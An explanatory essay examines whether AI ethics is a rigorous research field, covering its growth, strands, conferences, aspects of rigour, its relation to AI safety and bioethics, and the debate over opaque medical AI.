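# Is AI ethics a rigorous research field? Its quality, its public commentary and its relation to journalism

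## What AI ethics is and what "rigorous" can mean

AI ethics is research and commentary on the moral and social questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises. Philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists ask, for example, whether a court may use a computed risk score in bail decisions, who is responsible for a death that a self-driving car causes, and whether a machine could ever have rights. Critics inside and outside the field dispute how rigorous this work is, partly because people use "AI ethics" for very different texts and mean very different qualities by "rigorous".

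AI ethics is older than its name. Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*, start with Norbert Wiener, the MIT professor who coined the word "cybernetics" and warned in 1948 that computing machines had great potential for both good and evil. Scholars wrote little about the subject for decades. Borenstein and colleagues searched Google Scholar for works with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" or "ethical" in the title, and found no more than 12 in any year before 2016, then 21 in 2016, 45 in 2017, 128 in 2018 and 334 in 2019. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Ethics of AI and the Moral Responsibility of Philosophers*, an organiser of a 2016 seminar on the topic in New York recalls a modest turnout. Eighteen months later, a similar event in New Orleans had standing room only.

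Some of this growth reflects the growth of AI research as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts papers on "responsible AI", a wider category that includes security and safety, at six conferences. It found 329 in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. But at the four of these conferences that cover AI in general, such papers made up about 8 per cent of the total in 2025, roughly the same share as in 2019.

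### Three strands and where they publish

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, divide the field into three overlapping strands: philosophical, computational and critical.

The philosophical strand applies moral theory to machines. In Public Seminar, Peter Asaro, a scholar of media and technology, describes its early questions, such as whether programmers could get a computer to make ethical decisions and whether any computer could carry out the calculations required by utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. The computational strand treats fairness mathematically. An algorithm that learns to set salaries from past salaries will tend to offer women less, because employers paid women less; computational researchers define that disparity as a quantity, measure it and try to remove it. Critical researchers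 start with power, including who builds a system, who bears its errors and what history lies behind its data. Birhane and colleagues, who favour this strand, point to a computer system that the Kansas City police began using in the 1960s. It allocated officers based partly on the race of people arrested and the crimes recorded in each area, which led to heavier surveillance of Black residents.

A project can belong to more than one strand. Krafft and colleagues, whom Birhane and colleagues credit, worked with community organisers to design their toolkit for auditing AI systems, so the project is both computational and critical.

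The two main conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. AIES's chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy (*Proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2025). FAccT received 725 submissions in 2024, 812 in 2025 (FAccT, 2025) and 985 in 2026 (FAccT, 2026). Judging the field by these conferences alone would leave out much of the literature. *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) lists the journals that carry the most articles on AI and ethics. *AI & Society* comes first with 220, followed by the medical journal *BMJ Open* with 98, and education journals also rank high.

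### Five kinds of text

A research paper presents a study or an argument to other researchers, usually after some of them have reviewed it. An ethics guideline is a list of principles, such as fairness and transparency, that a company, government or professional body asks developers to follow. Google issued one while its employees were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video.

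Investigative reports are journalism. In the best known, from 2016, the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Researchers cite the report so often that Birhane and colleagues devoted a case study to it. Popular books are for general readers. Asaro counts several among the leading works of the critical strand, including those by Cathy O'Neil, Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin. In an opinion article, a writer argues for a view and need not offer new evidence.

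Readers can fairly expect a method section from a research paper but not from a newspaper column, and a guideline contains no findings to check. These differences are easy to miss because the same people write all five kinds of text and the labels are unreliable. For example, a university library record lists the piece by Borenstein and colleagues as a "Peer-Reviewed Article", although the abstract describes it as a column in which five scholars give their opinions. A critic who quotes such a column as typical AI ethics research is using the wrong kind of text, and so is a defender who cites it as reviewed evidence.

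### Six aspects of rigour

Rigour is the degree to which clear concepts, sound reasoning, suitable methods and honest reporting support a work's conclusions. AI researchers often reduce it to method, asking only whether someone applied the statistics correctly or tested a system on enough data. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) consider this too narrow and propose six aspects of rigour. For each, they ask whether researchers have made their choices explicit and whether those choices are appropriate. Their proposal is meant for AI research as a whole, but it draws heavily on the AI ethics literature, so it is reasonable to ask the same questions of that literature.

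*Epistemic* rigour concerns the background knowledge that a work takes for granted. A standard failure in AI research is software meant to detect criminality from a photograph, which depends on the discredited belief that faces reveal character. In AI ethics the failures are less glaring. Birhane and colleagues found that many papers use ProPublica's COMPAS data to try out fairness methods without asking how the data was collected, or what "re-offend" means where police watch some groups more closely than others. They fault Taskesen and colleagues, who used the data to demonstrate a statistical test of fairness. The test may be mathematically sound, but the demonstration is weak in what it assumes about the data. Fogliato and colleagues do better here because they investigated the assumption, looking for racial bias in the arrest records that risk scores may draw on.

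*Normative* rigour is about the values and professional norms behind a work. Olteanu and colleagues meet this standard themselves by disclosing that worry about vague concepts and speculative research led them to write, so readers can allow for it. Asaro's essay does less well. Asaro calls concern with the far-off consequences of AI largely a distraction, and even a form of ethics washing (using talk of ethics to improve a company's image or to put off regulation), because present harms are more immediate, tangible and avoidable. This argument relies on an assumed answer to the disputed question of how much a distant and very large harm should count against a near one.

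*Conceptual* rigour requires authors to define what they study. Birhane and colleagues do this well for one label but not for another. They call a paper "explicit" if it names the groups that a system harms, a definition anyone could apply. But their label "inadequate" covers papers that are "naive, ill-considered, ill-advised, or anti-equity", so an author who overlooked a possible misuse would receive the same label as one who argued against equality.

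*Methodological* rigour is the familiar aspect, and the same survey does well on it. Two people independently rated 91 per cent of the papers, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was above 0.9 on all three measures. Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers has a problem of construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Stanford HAI identifies papers by keywords, which pick up about 67 per cent of the papers at FAccT and 55 per cent of those at AIES, two conferences devoted to the subject. Some of the remaining papers may be about something else, but it is more likely that the keywords miss a good deal of AI ethics.

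*Reporting* rigour means presenting findings clearly and completely, including the awkward ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared AI ethics with AI safety, the neighbouring field that works to prevent accidents and catastrophes from AI systems. They had a language model score each paper on two scales and checked a subset by hand. Their agreement with the model was weak at first, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. They then read the model's reasons, changed some of their own ratings and reached 0.68 and 0.62. They report both pairs, so readers can see that the second is not independent confirmation. Qiu and colleagues fall short of this standard. They describe a growth phase from 2015 to 2019 but illustrate it with a rise from 11 publications in 2017 to 84 in 2021, after the phase ends. Those figures are also hard to reconcile with their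 total of 6,084 articles between 2015 and 2025.

The last aspect, *interpretative* rigour, covers the step from findings to claims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the two fields. But they measured whether a paper discusses the other field in any depth, and a researcher who studies hiring software and has no reason to mention AI safety is not refusing to engage. They are more careful about whether the two communities could work together. Counting papers cannot settle that question, so they leave it to sociologists and anthropologists.

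A work can therefore be strong on one aspect and weak on another, and an early fault can undermine the later steps. For example, if a concept is muddled, high agreement between raters shows only that they understood it in the same muddled way. Olteanu and colleagues do not regard their list as complete.

### What rigour should not be confused with

Being rigorous is different from being correct. A careful study can reach a false conclusion because its sample happened to be unrepresentative, and a columnist's guess can turn out to be true. Olteanu and colleagues adopt the standard that an interpretation should stand up to scrutiny given the same evidence. This standard concerns how well the evidence supports the interpretation, so a reader can apply it before anyone knows whether the interpretation is true.

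Usefulness is also separate from rigour. A proof that no computer could ever do the calculations of utilitarianism might be rigorous, but it would not help a hospital choose diagnostic software. Asaro's objection that company principles give little guidance on how to design software is about their usefulness. In its call for papers, AIES (2026) especially encourages authors to connect ethical claims to concrete legal, organisational or policy settings. Doing so may well make their papers more useful, but it does not correct faulty reasoning.

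Rigour does not require impartiality either. Birhane and colleagues say they prefer critical approaches, but they had two people rate nearly every paper, while Qiu and colleagues take no side in any dispute and their growth figures are inconsistent. An author's commitments do not show that the work is careless, but they are a reason to check it more closely, especially where a category such as "inadequate" includes a moral judgement.

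Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication, provides limited evidence of rigour. At FAccT in 2026, three reviewers read each paper that passed an initial screening, and 640 people wrote nearly 2,800 reviews in total. FAccT's programme chairs concede that some reviews lacked sufficient detail. They add that some reviewers suspected undisclosed use of language models in papers and had to spend time enforcing the rules on AI use instead of assessing the argument. FAccT accepted 33 per cent of submissions that year and 26.8 per cent the year before, but acceptance rates measure how selective a conference is, not how well its reviewers read. The papers that Birhane and colleagues rated "inadequate" had all passed review at FAccT or AIES.

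### Rigorous compared with what?

Calling a field "not rigorous" compares it with other fields, even when nobody names them. All research falls short of some ideal, so the claim that AI ethics in particular lacks rigour means that it falls further short than other fields with similar difficulties. The right comparison depends on the criticism. If the criticism is about careless statistics, the comparison is with machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. If it is about loose moral argument, the comparison is with academic philosophy. If it is about advice to practitioners, the closest match is bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biology. Researchers in these fields have also argued about rigour. Olteanu and colleagues cite, among other works, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, and *Disciplining Bioethics*,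 a 2012 article by Daniel Adler and Randi Zlotnik Shaul.

AI ethics can look unusually insular when it isn't compared with another field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75 per cent of AI ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and that 60 per cent of AI safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Most of the apparent insularity is therefore common to both fields, and the difference to explain is 15 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the 1,775 AI ethics papers are the complete output of two conferences, while the 1,780 AI safety papers include preprints gathered from selected laboratories and individuals.

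The same reasoning applies to lists of bad papers. Suppose that only 5 per cent of AI ethics papers are poor. FAccT accepted 325 papers in 2026, so a critic who read them all could expect to find about 16 poor ones, which is enough for a damning essay. If half the papers in the field were poor, the critic could expect to find 16 poor papers after reading about 32. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know how many papers the critic read and how the critic chose them.

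Birhane and colleagues come closer to judging the field as a whole, because they analysed 526 of the 535 papers that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to 2021. They found that 40 per cent of these papers mention no impact of algorithmic systems on any person or group, which a collection of examples could not have shown. But they did not rate machine learning or bioethics papers on the same scale, so the figure cannot show that AI ethics does worse than neighbouring fields. Defenders of the field cannot rely on a few excellent papers either, just as critics cannot rely on a few bad ones.

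## Whether AI ethics is one research field

A single paper can be rigorous or careless. Some critics make a broader charge against the field as a whole, and their argument has two premises:

1. A rigorous field has shared concepts, methods and standards.
2. AI ethics lacks them.
3. Therefore AI ethics is not a rigorous field.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. It counts only against treating AI ethics as one body of knowledge, with results that outsiders can look up and experts who can speak for it. A study of hiring software can still be careful even if it has little in common with other papers on AI ethics.

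People who work on AI ethics disagree about the second premise. Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, wrote that scholars were slowly building a canonical literature and a stock of standard cases. Estrada was giving an insider's impression and offered no count to support it.

### What 221 articles share

For *What do academics say about artificial intelligence ethics?* (2022), the political scientist Onur Bakiner searched for eight phrases, including "AI ethics", "ethical AI" and "responsible AI", and analysed 221 peer-reviewed articles from medicine, law, science and engineering, and business and marketing. Bakiner counted how often the articles mentioned terms from prepared lists, such as "privacy concern" or "human in the loop", then collected the five words on either side of a term to see what authors meant by it. Finally, Bakiner mapped which authors the articles cited.

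Some concepts, problems and proposed solutions recur in all four areas, but their meaning varies. In medical articles "race" tends to appear near "bias", while in law articles it also appears near "discrimination" and terms from criminal justice. The articles share very few citations, and only a small number mention any major philosophical tradition or concept. Bakiner concludes that it may be premature to speak of a canon or a coherent field.

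Slides from an earlier pilot, *What is AI Ethics?*, report that 28 per cent of 107 articles from medicine, law, and science and engineering mentioned a philosophical paradigm. That gives a rough idea of what "a small number" might mean, but Bakiner called the result tentative, and it does not describe the later, larger sample.

Neither sample has a category for philosophy. This greatly affects the finding about philosophical traditions, because the scholars most likely to discuss them publish in journals that the categories leave out. Bakiner's result is good evidence about how doctors, lawyers, engineers and business scholars write about AI ethics, but poor evidence that AI ethics as a whole has no philosophical basis.

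This objection applies less to the citation result, but that result needs a comparison. Law reviews and medical journals probably cite few of the same works on most subjects. Showing that AI ethics is unusually fragmented would require counting shared citations on another topic that all four areas write about, such as data protection.

Searching for the names of traditions may also miss some moral reasoning. An author who argues that a hospital must not use patients' data without consent is relying on a duty, even without mentioning Kant. Hafner, Hammerschmidt and Stolz (2024), in *Analyzing The Use of Ethical Theories Within AI Ethics Research*, looked for implicit as well as explicit uses of theory in 61 papers from information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. About 59 per cent of the papers used duty-based ethics. Less than 5 per cent used consequentialism, which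 judges acts by their results, and less than 5 per cent used virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Hafner and colleagues had already removed papers without an ethical theory, so these figures show which theories are preferred by authors who use one, but not how many authors do.

There is some support for Bakiner on that second point. *A survey of AI ethics in business literature*, which covers 2000 to 2021, found so few articles arguing from a main school of ethics that it was hard to connect the issues with the theories. Explicit theory therefore seems to be scarce outside philosophy.

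### What papers at the two main conferences share

FAccT and AIES are better places to look for a common core, because people from several disciplines submit papers to both. Birhane and colleagues, who surveyed 526 of these papers, describe the field as plural, with competing and sometimes contradictory values, methods and goals, and some of their counts support that description.

They classed a paper as "concrete" if it dealt with existing applications or particular groups of people, and as "abstract" if it treated ideas such as fairness or harm without that context, for example through thought experiments or mathematics alone. Of the papers, 272 (52 per cent) were concrete and 254 were abstract. They also rated how seriously each paper treated the unequal effects of AI systems on different groups. Forty per cent mentioned no effect on anyone, 31 per cent mentioned unequal effects only weakly,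 and 17 per cent discussed them substantively without making them the main subject.

The two conferences grew more alike, though. In 2018, 70 per cent of AIES papers mentioned no effects on people, against 12 per cent at FAccT. By 2021 the figures were 34 and 22 per cent. The 2018 FAccT figure represents only two papers, so the size of the original gap is uncertain, but the fall at AIES is large and is based on many more papers. Across both conferences, the share of papers that treated unequal effects as a main or substantial concern rose from 12 to 37 per cent.

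A problem with the rating scheme is also evidence against the second premise. Birhane and colleagues had trouble scoring a paper about what counts as good behaviour in China's social credit system and how it relates to material reward, because it was hard to fit into the "fairness" template that most FAccT and AIES papers seem to follow. A common template is a form of shared method, though a narrow one. The conferences also share a case, ProPublica's COMPAS investigation.

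The conference papers differ most from Bakiner's sample on gender. Bakiner lists gender inequality among the problems that the 221 articles do not prominently mention, while Birhane and colleagues found that race and gender were by far the most common dimensions when papers named the groups affected. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Bakiner searched for set phrases and Birhane and colleagues read for affected groups. Still, someone who read only one of the studies would get a very different idea of what AI ethics is about from someone who read only the other. The second premise looks strong if "AI ethics" means everything that any profession publishes on the subject, but much weaker if it means the work at these two conferences.

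### The split between ethics and safety

Critics also point to the distance between AI ethics and AI safety. Papers in one rarely refer to papers in the other, as the first section reported. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied who writes papers with whom.

One study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on ethics or safety. Papers with only ethics keywords counted as ethics (2,959), those with only safety keywords as safety (2,874), and those with both as mixed (609). The study labelled authors by adding up the scores of their papers, then linked the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection to their co-authors.

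Of the collaborations counted, 83.1 per cent joined two people from the same camp. With two camps of similar size, random pairing would give about 50 per cent, so the separation looks large. The figure may overstate it for two reasons.

One problem is that the labels depend partly on the collaborations. An author's label comes from that author's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so some agreement between their labels is guaranteed. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among the authors, but shuffling removes this built-in agreement, so the real network looks more divided by comparison.

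The other problem is the treatment of mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller classify 2,328 of the 4,564 regular authors, or 51 per cent, as mixed, meaning that they have used the vocabulary of both camps. Yet the headline figure of 83.1 per cent agrees with their separate figures for safety researchers (73.5 per cent) and ethics researchers (68.2 per cent) only if every collaboration is between people with one of two labels. The calculation must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. With so many mixed authors, the divide is less stark than the headline figure makes it look.

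Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few well-connected people hold the two communities together. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the communities, but the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the ethics and safety labels are shuffled. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from how co-authorship works in AI research generally. Their result on distance is more telling, because 16.9 per cent of ethics–safety pairs are connected by five or fewer links, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

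None of this measures how united AI ethics is. If anything, the finding that ethics researchers mostly write with each other suggests a recognisable community. A critic can use the study to argue that AI ethics and AI safety are separate fields, but that is different from arguing that AI ethics is not a field.

### Two attempts to put the field in order

Philosophers have tried to supply the order that critics find missing. Lambrecht and Moreno, writing in the *American Philosophical Quarterly* in 2024, offer a definition meant to improve the field rather than to record how people now use its name. A research question counts as AI ethics if and only if

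- it is novel, or
- it is applied and has gained new importance through the development of AI.

They argue that the lack of such a definition contributes to six problems: ethics washing and lobbying, limited applicability, dilution of the field, conceptual bloating, the costs of AI ethics, and an internal dispute. The link to dilution is clear, since any paper with "AI" in the title can count as part of a field without a boundary. The link to some of the other problems is less clear. A company that benefits from vague talk about ethics has no reason to adopt a stricter definition, and people who agree on which questions belong to the field can still disagree about which deserve funding.

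Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, takes a different approach and divides the field by what its researchers are trying to do.

| Kind | What researchers study | Example of a question | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics *and* AI | Whether a system's tasks and goals fit existing moral and political commitments | Do people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision? | Law, moral and political philosophy |
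| Ethics *in* AI | How to build such commitments into the data, the training and the resulting model | Which concept of privacy can engineers implement? | AI, management |
| Ethics *of* AI | How a system and the practices around it shape each other | How do AI systems affect the relation between doctor and patient? | Applied ethics, philosophy of technology, social science |

People in each kind also need to know enough about the others' subjects to talk to them. Ratti doubts that any one AI ethicist can cover all three.

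The kinds can use the same theory for different purposes. Ratti's example is the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges social arrangements by what people are really free to do and be. A United Nations plan from 2019 applies it from outside, to assess whether AI serves development goals. London and Heidari turned it into a formal model for designing systems that assist people. Ratti applies it to a well-known program that estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get treatment, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. In the terms of the capability approach, its designers had assumed that everyone could turn medical services into health equally easily.

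Ratti uses the division to answer Fazelpour and Danks, who had objected that technical work on fairness tends to take its moral concepts for granted. Ratti replies that defending those concepts is a job for people in ethics *and* AI, so it is unfair to demand it of people in ethics *in* AI. Ratti is right about who should write the defence, but engineers still need one, because any conclusion that their system is fair depends on the measure of fairness they chose. They may borrow a justification from a philosopher, but they have to check that it fits their case.

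*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2024), the introduction to the journal issue that contains Lambrecht and Moreno's article, includes two questions that may lie at the edge of the field and can test how well the two schemes handle such questions. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, writes in it that drawing common themes out of the issue's articles would be "too tough".

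The first example is the question of whether companies may train AI systems on copyrighted books without the authors' permission. Floridi lists copyright among the unprecedented problems that AI creates, but one could object that people have argued about copying for centuries. Lambrecht and Moreno's definition covers the question either way, because it includes old questions that have gained new importance, as this one plainly has. Ratti's scheme divides it into three questions: whether the practice wrongs authors (ethics *and* AI), how to keep protected works out of the training data (ethics *in* AI), and how machine-written text affects writing as a profession (ethics *of* AI). This division helps people decide whom to ask, but it doesn't settle whether the subject belongs to AI ethics or to copyright law.

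The second question is whether it is wrong to run AI systems on electricity that adds to climate change. Lambrecht and Moreno's definition also covers this question, because it is applied and the growth of AI has made it more pressing. But the definition sets no minimum for how much more important AI must make a question, so a dispute over farmland near a planned data centre would seem to qualify too. A definition that broad does little to prevent dilution of the field. It is better at excluding papers that use AI only as the setting for an old problem whose importance has not changed.

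Electricity use is harder to place in Ratti's scheme. The power a system uses is not one of its tasks or goals, and the harm is the same whether the system diagnoses cancer or writes advertisements. It could go under ethics *in* AI, as a matter of designing smaller models or better hardware. Ratti counts hardware as part of a system's structure but concentrates on data, algorithms and models. The scheme has no obvious place for the question of whether anyone should build the system at all, given what it consumes.

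Lambrecht and Moreno's scheme sets a test for membership that is easy to pass. Ratti's scheme deals mainly with skills rather than membership. It is more helpful for judging rigour, because a reader who knows a paper's aim can choose a suitable standard for it.

### Does a rigorous field need to be unified?

This casts doubt on the first premise. A subject that draws on several disciplines can apply several standards. A survey of patients needs a sound sample, a proof needs valid steps, and a legal argument needs an accurate reading of the law. There is no reason to expect one method to serve all three, and a field that imposed one would probably become less rigorous. Agreement within a field also does not guarantee quality, since astrologers share concepts, methods and a canon.

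Bioethics is a useful comparison because it is older than AI ethics and has a similar mix of disciplines. Ratti notes that within bioethics, clinical ethics and research ethics have standard training, recognised professional roles and textbooks, while AI ethics is only beginning to acquire them. Yet bioethics has no common method and perhaps no single research community.

Holm and Williams-Jones (2006), in *Global bioethics*, reasoned that if bioethics were one worldwide field, a Danish bioethicist would read the same books and cite the same authors as an American one. They examined links between the websites of bioethics institutions, who cited whom, and who bought which books. All three showed regional or institutional differences. The websites, for example, fell into four main clusters (national ethics bodies, British universities, American universities and American regulators) with few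 links between them. They call these analyses exploratory, and they studied differences between places more than differences in method. But their result resembles Bakiner's closely enough that a critic who uses Bakiner's result against AI ethics should be ready to criticize bioethics on the same grounds.

Empirical bioethics offers more direct evidence on method. It combines social science with moral argument to reach conclusions about what people ought to do. Ives, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *Standards of practice in empirical bioethics research*, cite a review that found 32 distinct methodologies for doing this and no generally accepted one. They brought together 16 researchers from five European countries, who agreed on 15 standards after small-group discussions and an online vote. The standards fall into six domains, with empirical and normative work in separate domains, so the researchers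 still agreed on different standards for the two kinds of work.

They also disagreed about what such standards are for. Carter (2018), in *Debating diversity*, admired the exercise but wanted readers to treat the standards as the record of a conversation, not as a tool for limiting how the field develops. In their reply, *Setting standards for empirical bioethics research*, Dunn, Ives and colleagues (2018) accepted that setting standards also limits what counts as empirical bioethics.

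A critic could respond that bioethics is not rigorous either. That is consistent, but the critic would have to give up the claim that something is wrong with AI ethics in particular. It would also make the first premise very demanding, since much work in public health or environmental policy would fail for the same reason.

A weaker version of the premise is more plausible: a rigorous field needs a suitable standard for each kind of work, and some way to judge work that combines them. AI ethics can borrow the standards for each kind from philosophy, statistics, law and social science. Combined work is harder to judge, partly because disciplines differ over what an author has to explain. *Beyond Binaries* points out that traditional bioethics often treats its method as needing no explanation, whereas social scientists put theirs at the centre of a paper. A philosopher reviewing for a social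 science journal, or a social scientist reviewing for a philosophy journal, may mistake an unfamiliar convention for a fault, or miss a real fault because the paper's form looks respectable.

The medical program that Ratti discusses shows how much expertise such a review can require. A statistician can check whether equally sick patients received different scores, and a health economist can check whether spending is a good measure of need. Neither is specially qualified to decide which patients should get extra care first. A paper that covers all three questions needs reviewers who can together judge every step, and enough space to defend its choices. The review that Ives and colleagues cite found that authors in empirical bioethics have no standard approach, so they must justify each choice of method from first principles, and journals rarely give them the space to do so.

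## Whether the moral arguments are good philosophy

A paper can get its statistics and its law right and still argue badly about what anyone should do. Critics who call AI ethics weak philosophy usually have one failure in mind:

1. A conclusion about what people ought to do needs a normative premise, meaning a claim about what is good or what ought to be done, and the author has to defend it.
2. Much writing on AI ethics supplies no such premise.
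3. Therefore many of its conclusions are unsupported.

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Facts about a hiring program, for example, can't show that an employer should stop using it unless we add a claim about how employers should treat applicants.

The demand for a defence is too strong if taken literally. Every defence relies on further premises, so an author who had to defend them all would never finish. Authors in every field also leave out obvious premises, such as that it is bad for patients to die unnecessarily. A fairer requirement is that readers can work out the premise, and that the author defends it if informed readers would dispute it.

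### "This medical AI is opaque, so it should not be used"

Some of the most accurate medical AI systems are opaque. Programmers give such a system many examples, such as retina scans that doctors have labelled as healthy or diseased, instead of writing rules for recognising a disease. The system then adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that someone could describe the whole calculation, but the description would be too complicated for a person to understand.

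Many people conclude that because an AI system is opaque, doctors should not use it. The premise is a factual claim, but the conclusion is about what doctors should do. The simplest additional premise that would connect them is that doctors should never use something if nobody can explain how it works.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London gives good reasons to reject that premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. If the premise were true, all those prescriptions would have been wrong, which few people would accept.

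London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London argues that careful testing is a better guide than theory when knowledge of causes is this patchy.

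Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and an opaque system would detect it in 950 of them and a transparent one in 920. A hospital that chose the transparent system would miss 30 more patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the loss.

These examples refute one premise, but the conclusion might follow from another, perhaps that doctors should not use a tool unless they can tell when it is likely to fail. Lithium meets this standard better than many AI systems do. Blackman and Veerapen quote some of London's critics, who say that the results of drug trials usually carry over to other hospitals, whereas an AI system can fail after a small change in conditions. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease beat specialists during development, but poor lighting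 at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can compare their patient with the people in the training data. This requires knowing how developers built and tested the system, but not why it gave a particular answer. The comparison would help with a patient's age or ethnicity, but it would not have helped with the lighting, which does not appear in a table of patients' characteristics. A trial at the Thai hospital would have revealed the problem, so this premise supports a rule against using any system, transparent or not, in places where nobody has tested it.

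Testing can miss errors too. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared systems for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network, the kind of system described above, was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Patients might have died if a hospital had used these ratings to decide who could safely go home.

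London replies that the system correctly predicted who would die under normal treatment, and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different decision. That is true, but someone has to notice the mistake. More records from the same hospitals would not expose it, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received the extra care. A trial in which doctors acted on the ratings might expose it, but it would put asthmatic patients at risk. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see how much weight asthma carried and change it. So opacity is a drawback even for someone who cares only about saving lives. It is less clear that explanations help doctors at the bedside. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

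A different premise is that patients have a right to an explanation before they consent to treatment. Comparison with existing medicine again supports London's view. Patients can normally consent if they know a treatment's risks and benefits, even when its mechanism is unknown. Doctors also diagnose "idiopathic" illnesses, which have no known cause, and Blackman and Veerapen note that the literature doesn't treat these diagnoses as a problem for consent. One author they quote replies that understanding a diagnosis can give a patient some dignity. This is a good reason to provide explanations where possible, but it hardly justifies withholding a better test from someone who wants it.

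The lithium example is weakest when patients compete for treatment. Prescribing lithium to one person takes nothing away from another, but giving someone the last intensive care bed leaves other patients without it. According to *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), accuracy is not enough to make the allocation of scarce medical resources fair, because fairness also requires public reasons and a way to challenge decisions. O’Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, thinks that the organisation using the AI system owes the justification and has to show that its goals are legitimate and that the system's output serves them. It can do this without explaining how the system produced that output.

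O'Hara's answer works less well for an individual than for a policy. A hospital can explain why it gives beds to the patients most likely to benefit. But if a patient asks why the system rated her chances as poor, and the staff know only that it did, she has nothing specific to challenge. Blackman and Veerapen rely on a human decision-maker to give reasons, which helps only if that person has reasons besides the rating. This premise therefore supports the limited conclusion that hospitals should not allocate scarce treatment on the basis of an opaque rating alone.

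An author who writes only "this system is opaque, so it should not be used" could be making any of these arguments. Readers who already dislike the system may each supply a different premise and believe they agree.

### The charge of amateurism

Donald Clark, who runs an AI company and gives talks about AI, made a much broader accusation in *Why is ‘AI and Ethics’ work mostly a waste of time?* (2021). Clark writes that people in the field respond with blank stares when asked which moral philosophy they are using, and suspects that few could distinguish the Golden Rule (treat others as you would like them to treat you) from Kant's categorical imperative (act only on principles that you could want everyone to follow). Clark also says they confuse design faults with ethical problems, attribute human qualities to software, look for the bias they expect to find and pass off activism as ethics.

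Clark names no research papers and singles out only one book for criticism, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil's popular book about harmful algorithms. The blank stares are evidence only about the people Clark has met. A good moral argument also doesn't require knowledge of Kant. A nurse who has never read philosophy can see that a hospital should not test a device on patients without telling them, and can say why.

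The distinction between design and ethics is also less sharp than Clark suggests. Clark's Alexa speaker used to struggle with a Scottish accent, a design fault that was a minor nuisance. The same fault in an emergency telephone line would raise the ethical questions of whether to launch the service before fixing it and whether callers with Scottish accents should bear the risk in the meantime.

Clark's own reasoning also relies on an undefended assumption. Clark says that cars kill about 1.5 million people a year and attract little moral concern, yet people cry racism over a badly calibrated hand sanitiser. This is a criticism only if moral concern should be proportional to the number of deaths, and anyone who thinks that unequal treatment is wrong in itself will reject that. But Clark also remarks that many drugs are known to be safe and effective although nobody knows exactly how they work,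 which is essentially London's point. London makes it better because he identifies the principle that the drugs refute, considers replies and says what should replace the principle.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, accepted many of Clark's criticisms, especially as applied to the popular press. But he replied that the vast majority of work in the field is nuanced and well thought out. When another of Clark's posts complained of "amateur moralising", Downes largely agreed. Neither of them counted anything, so both views are impressions of a very large literature.

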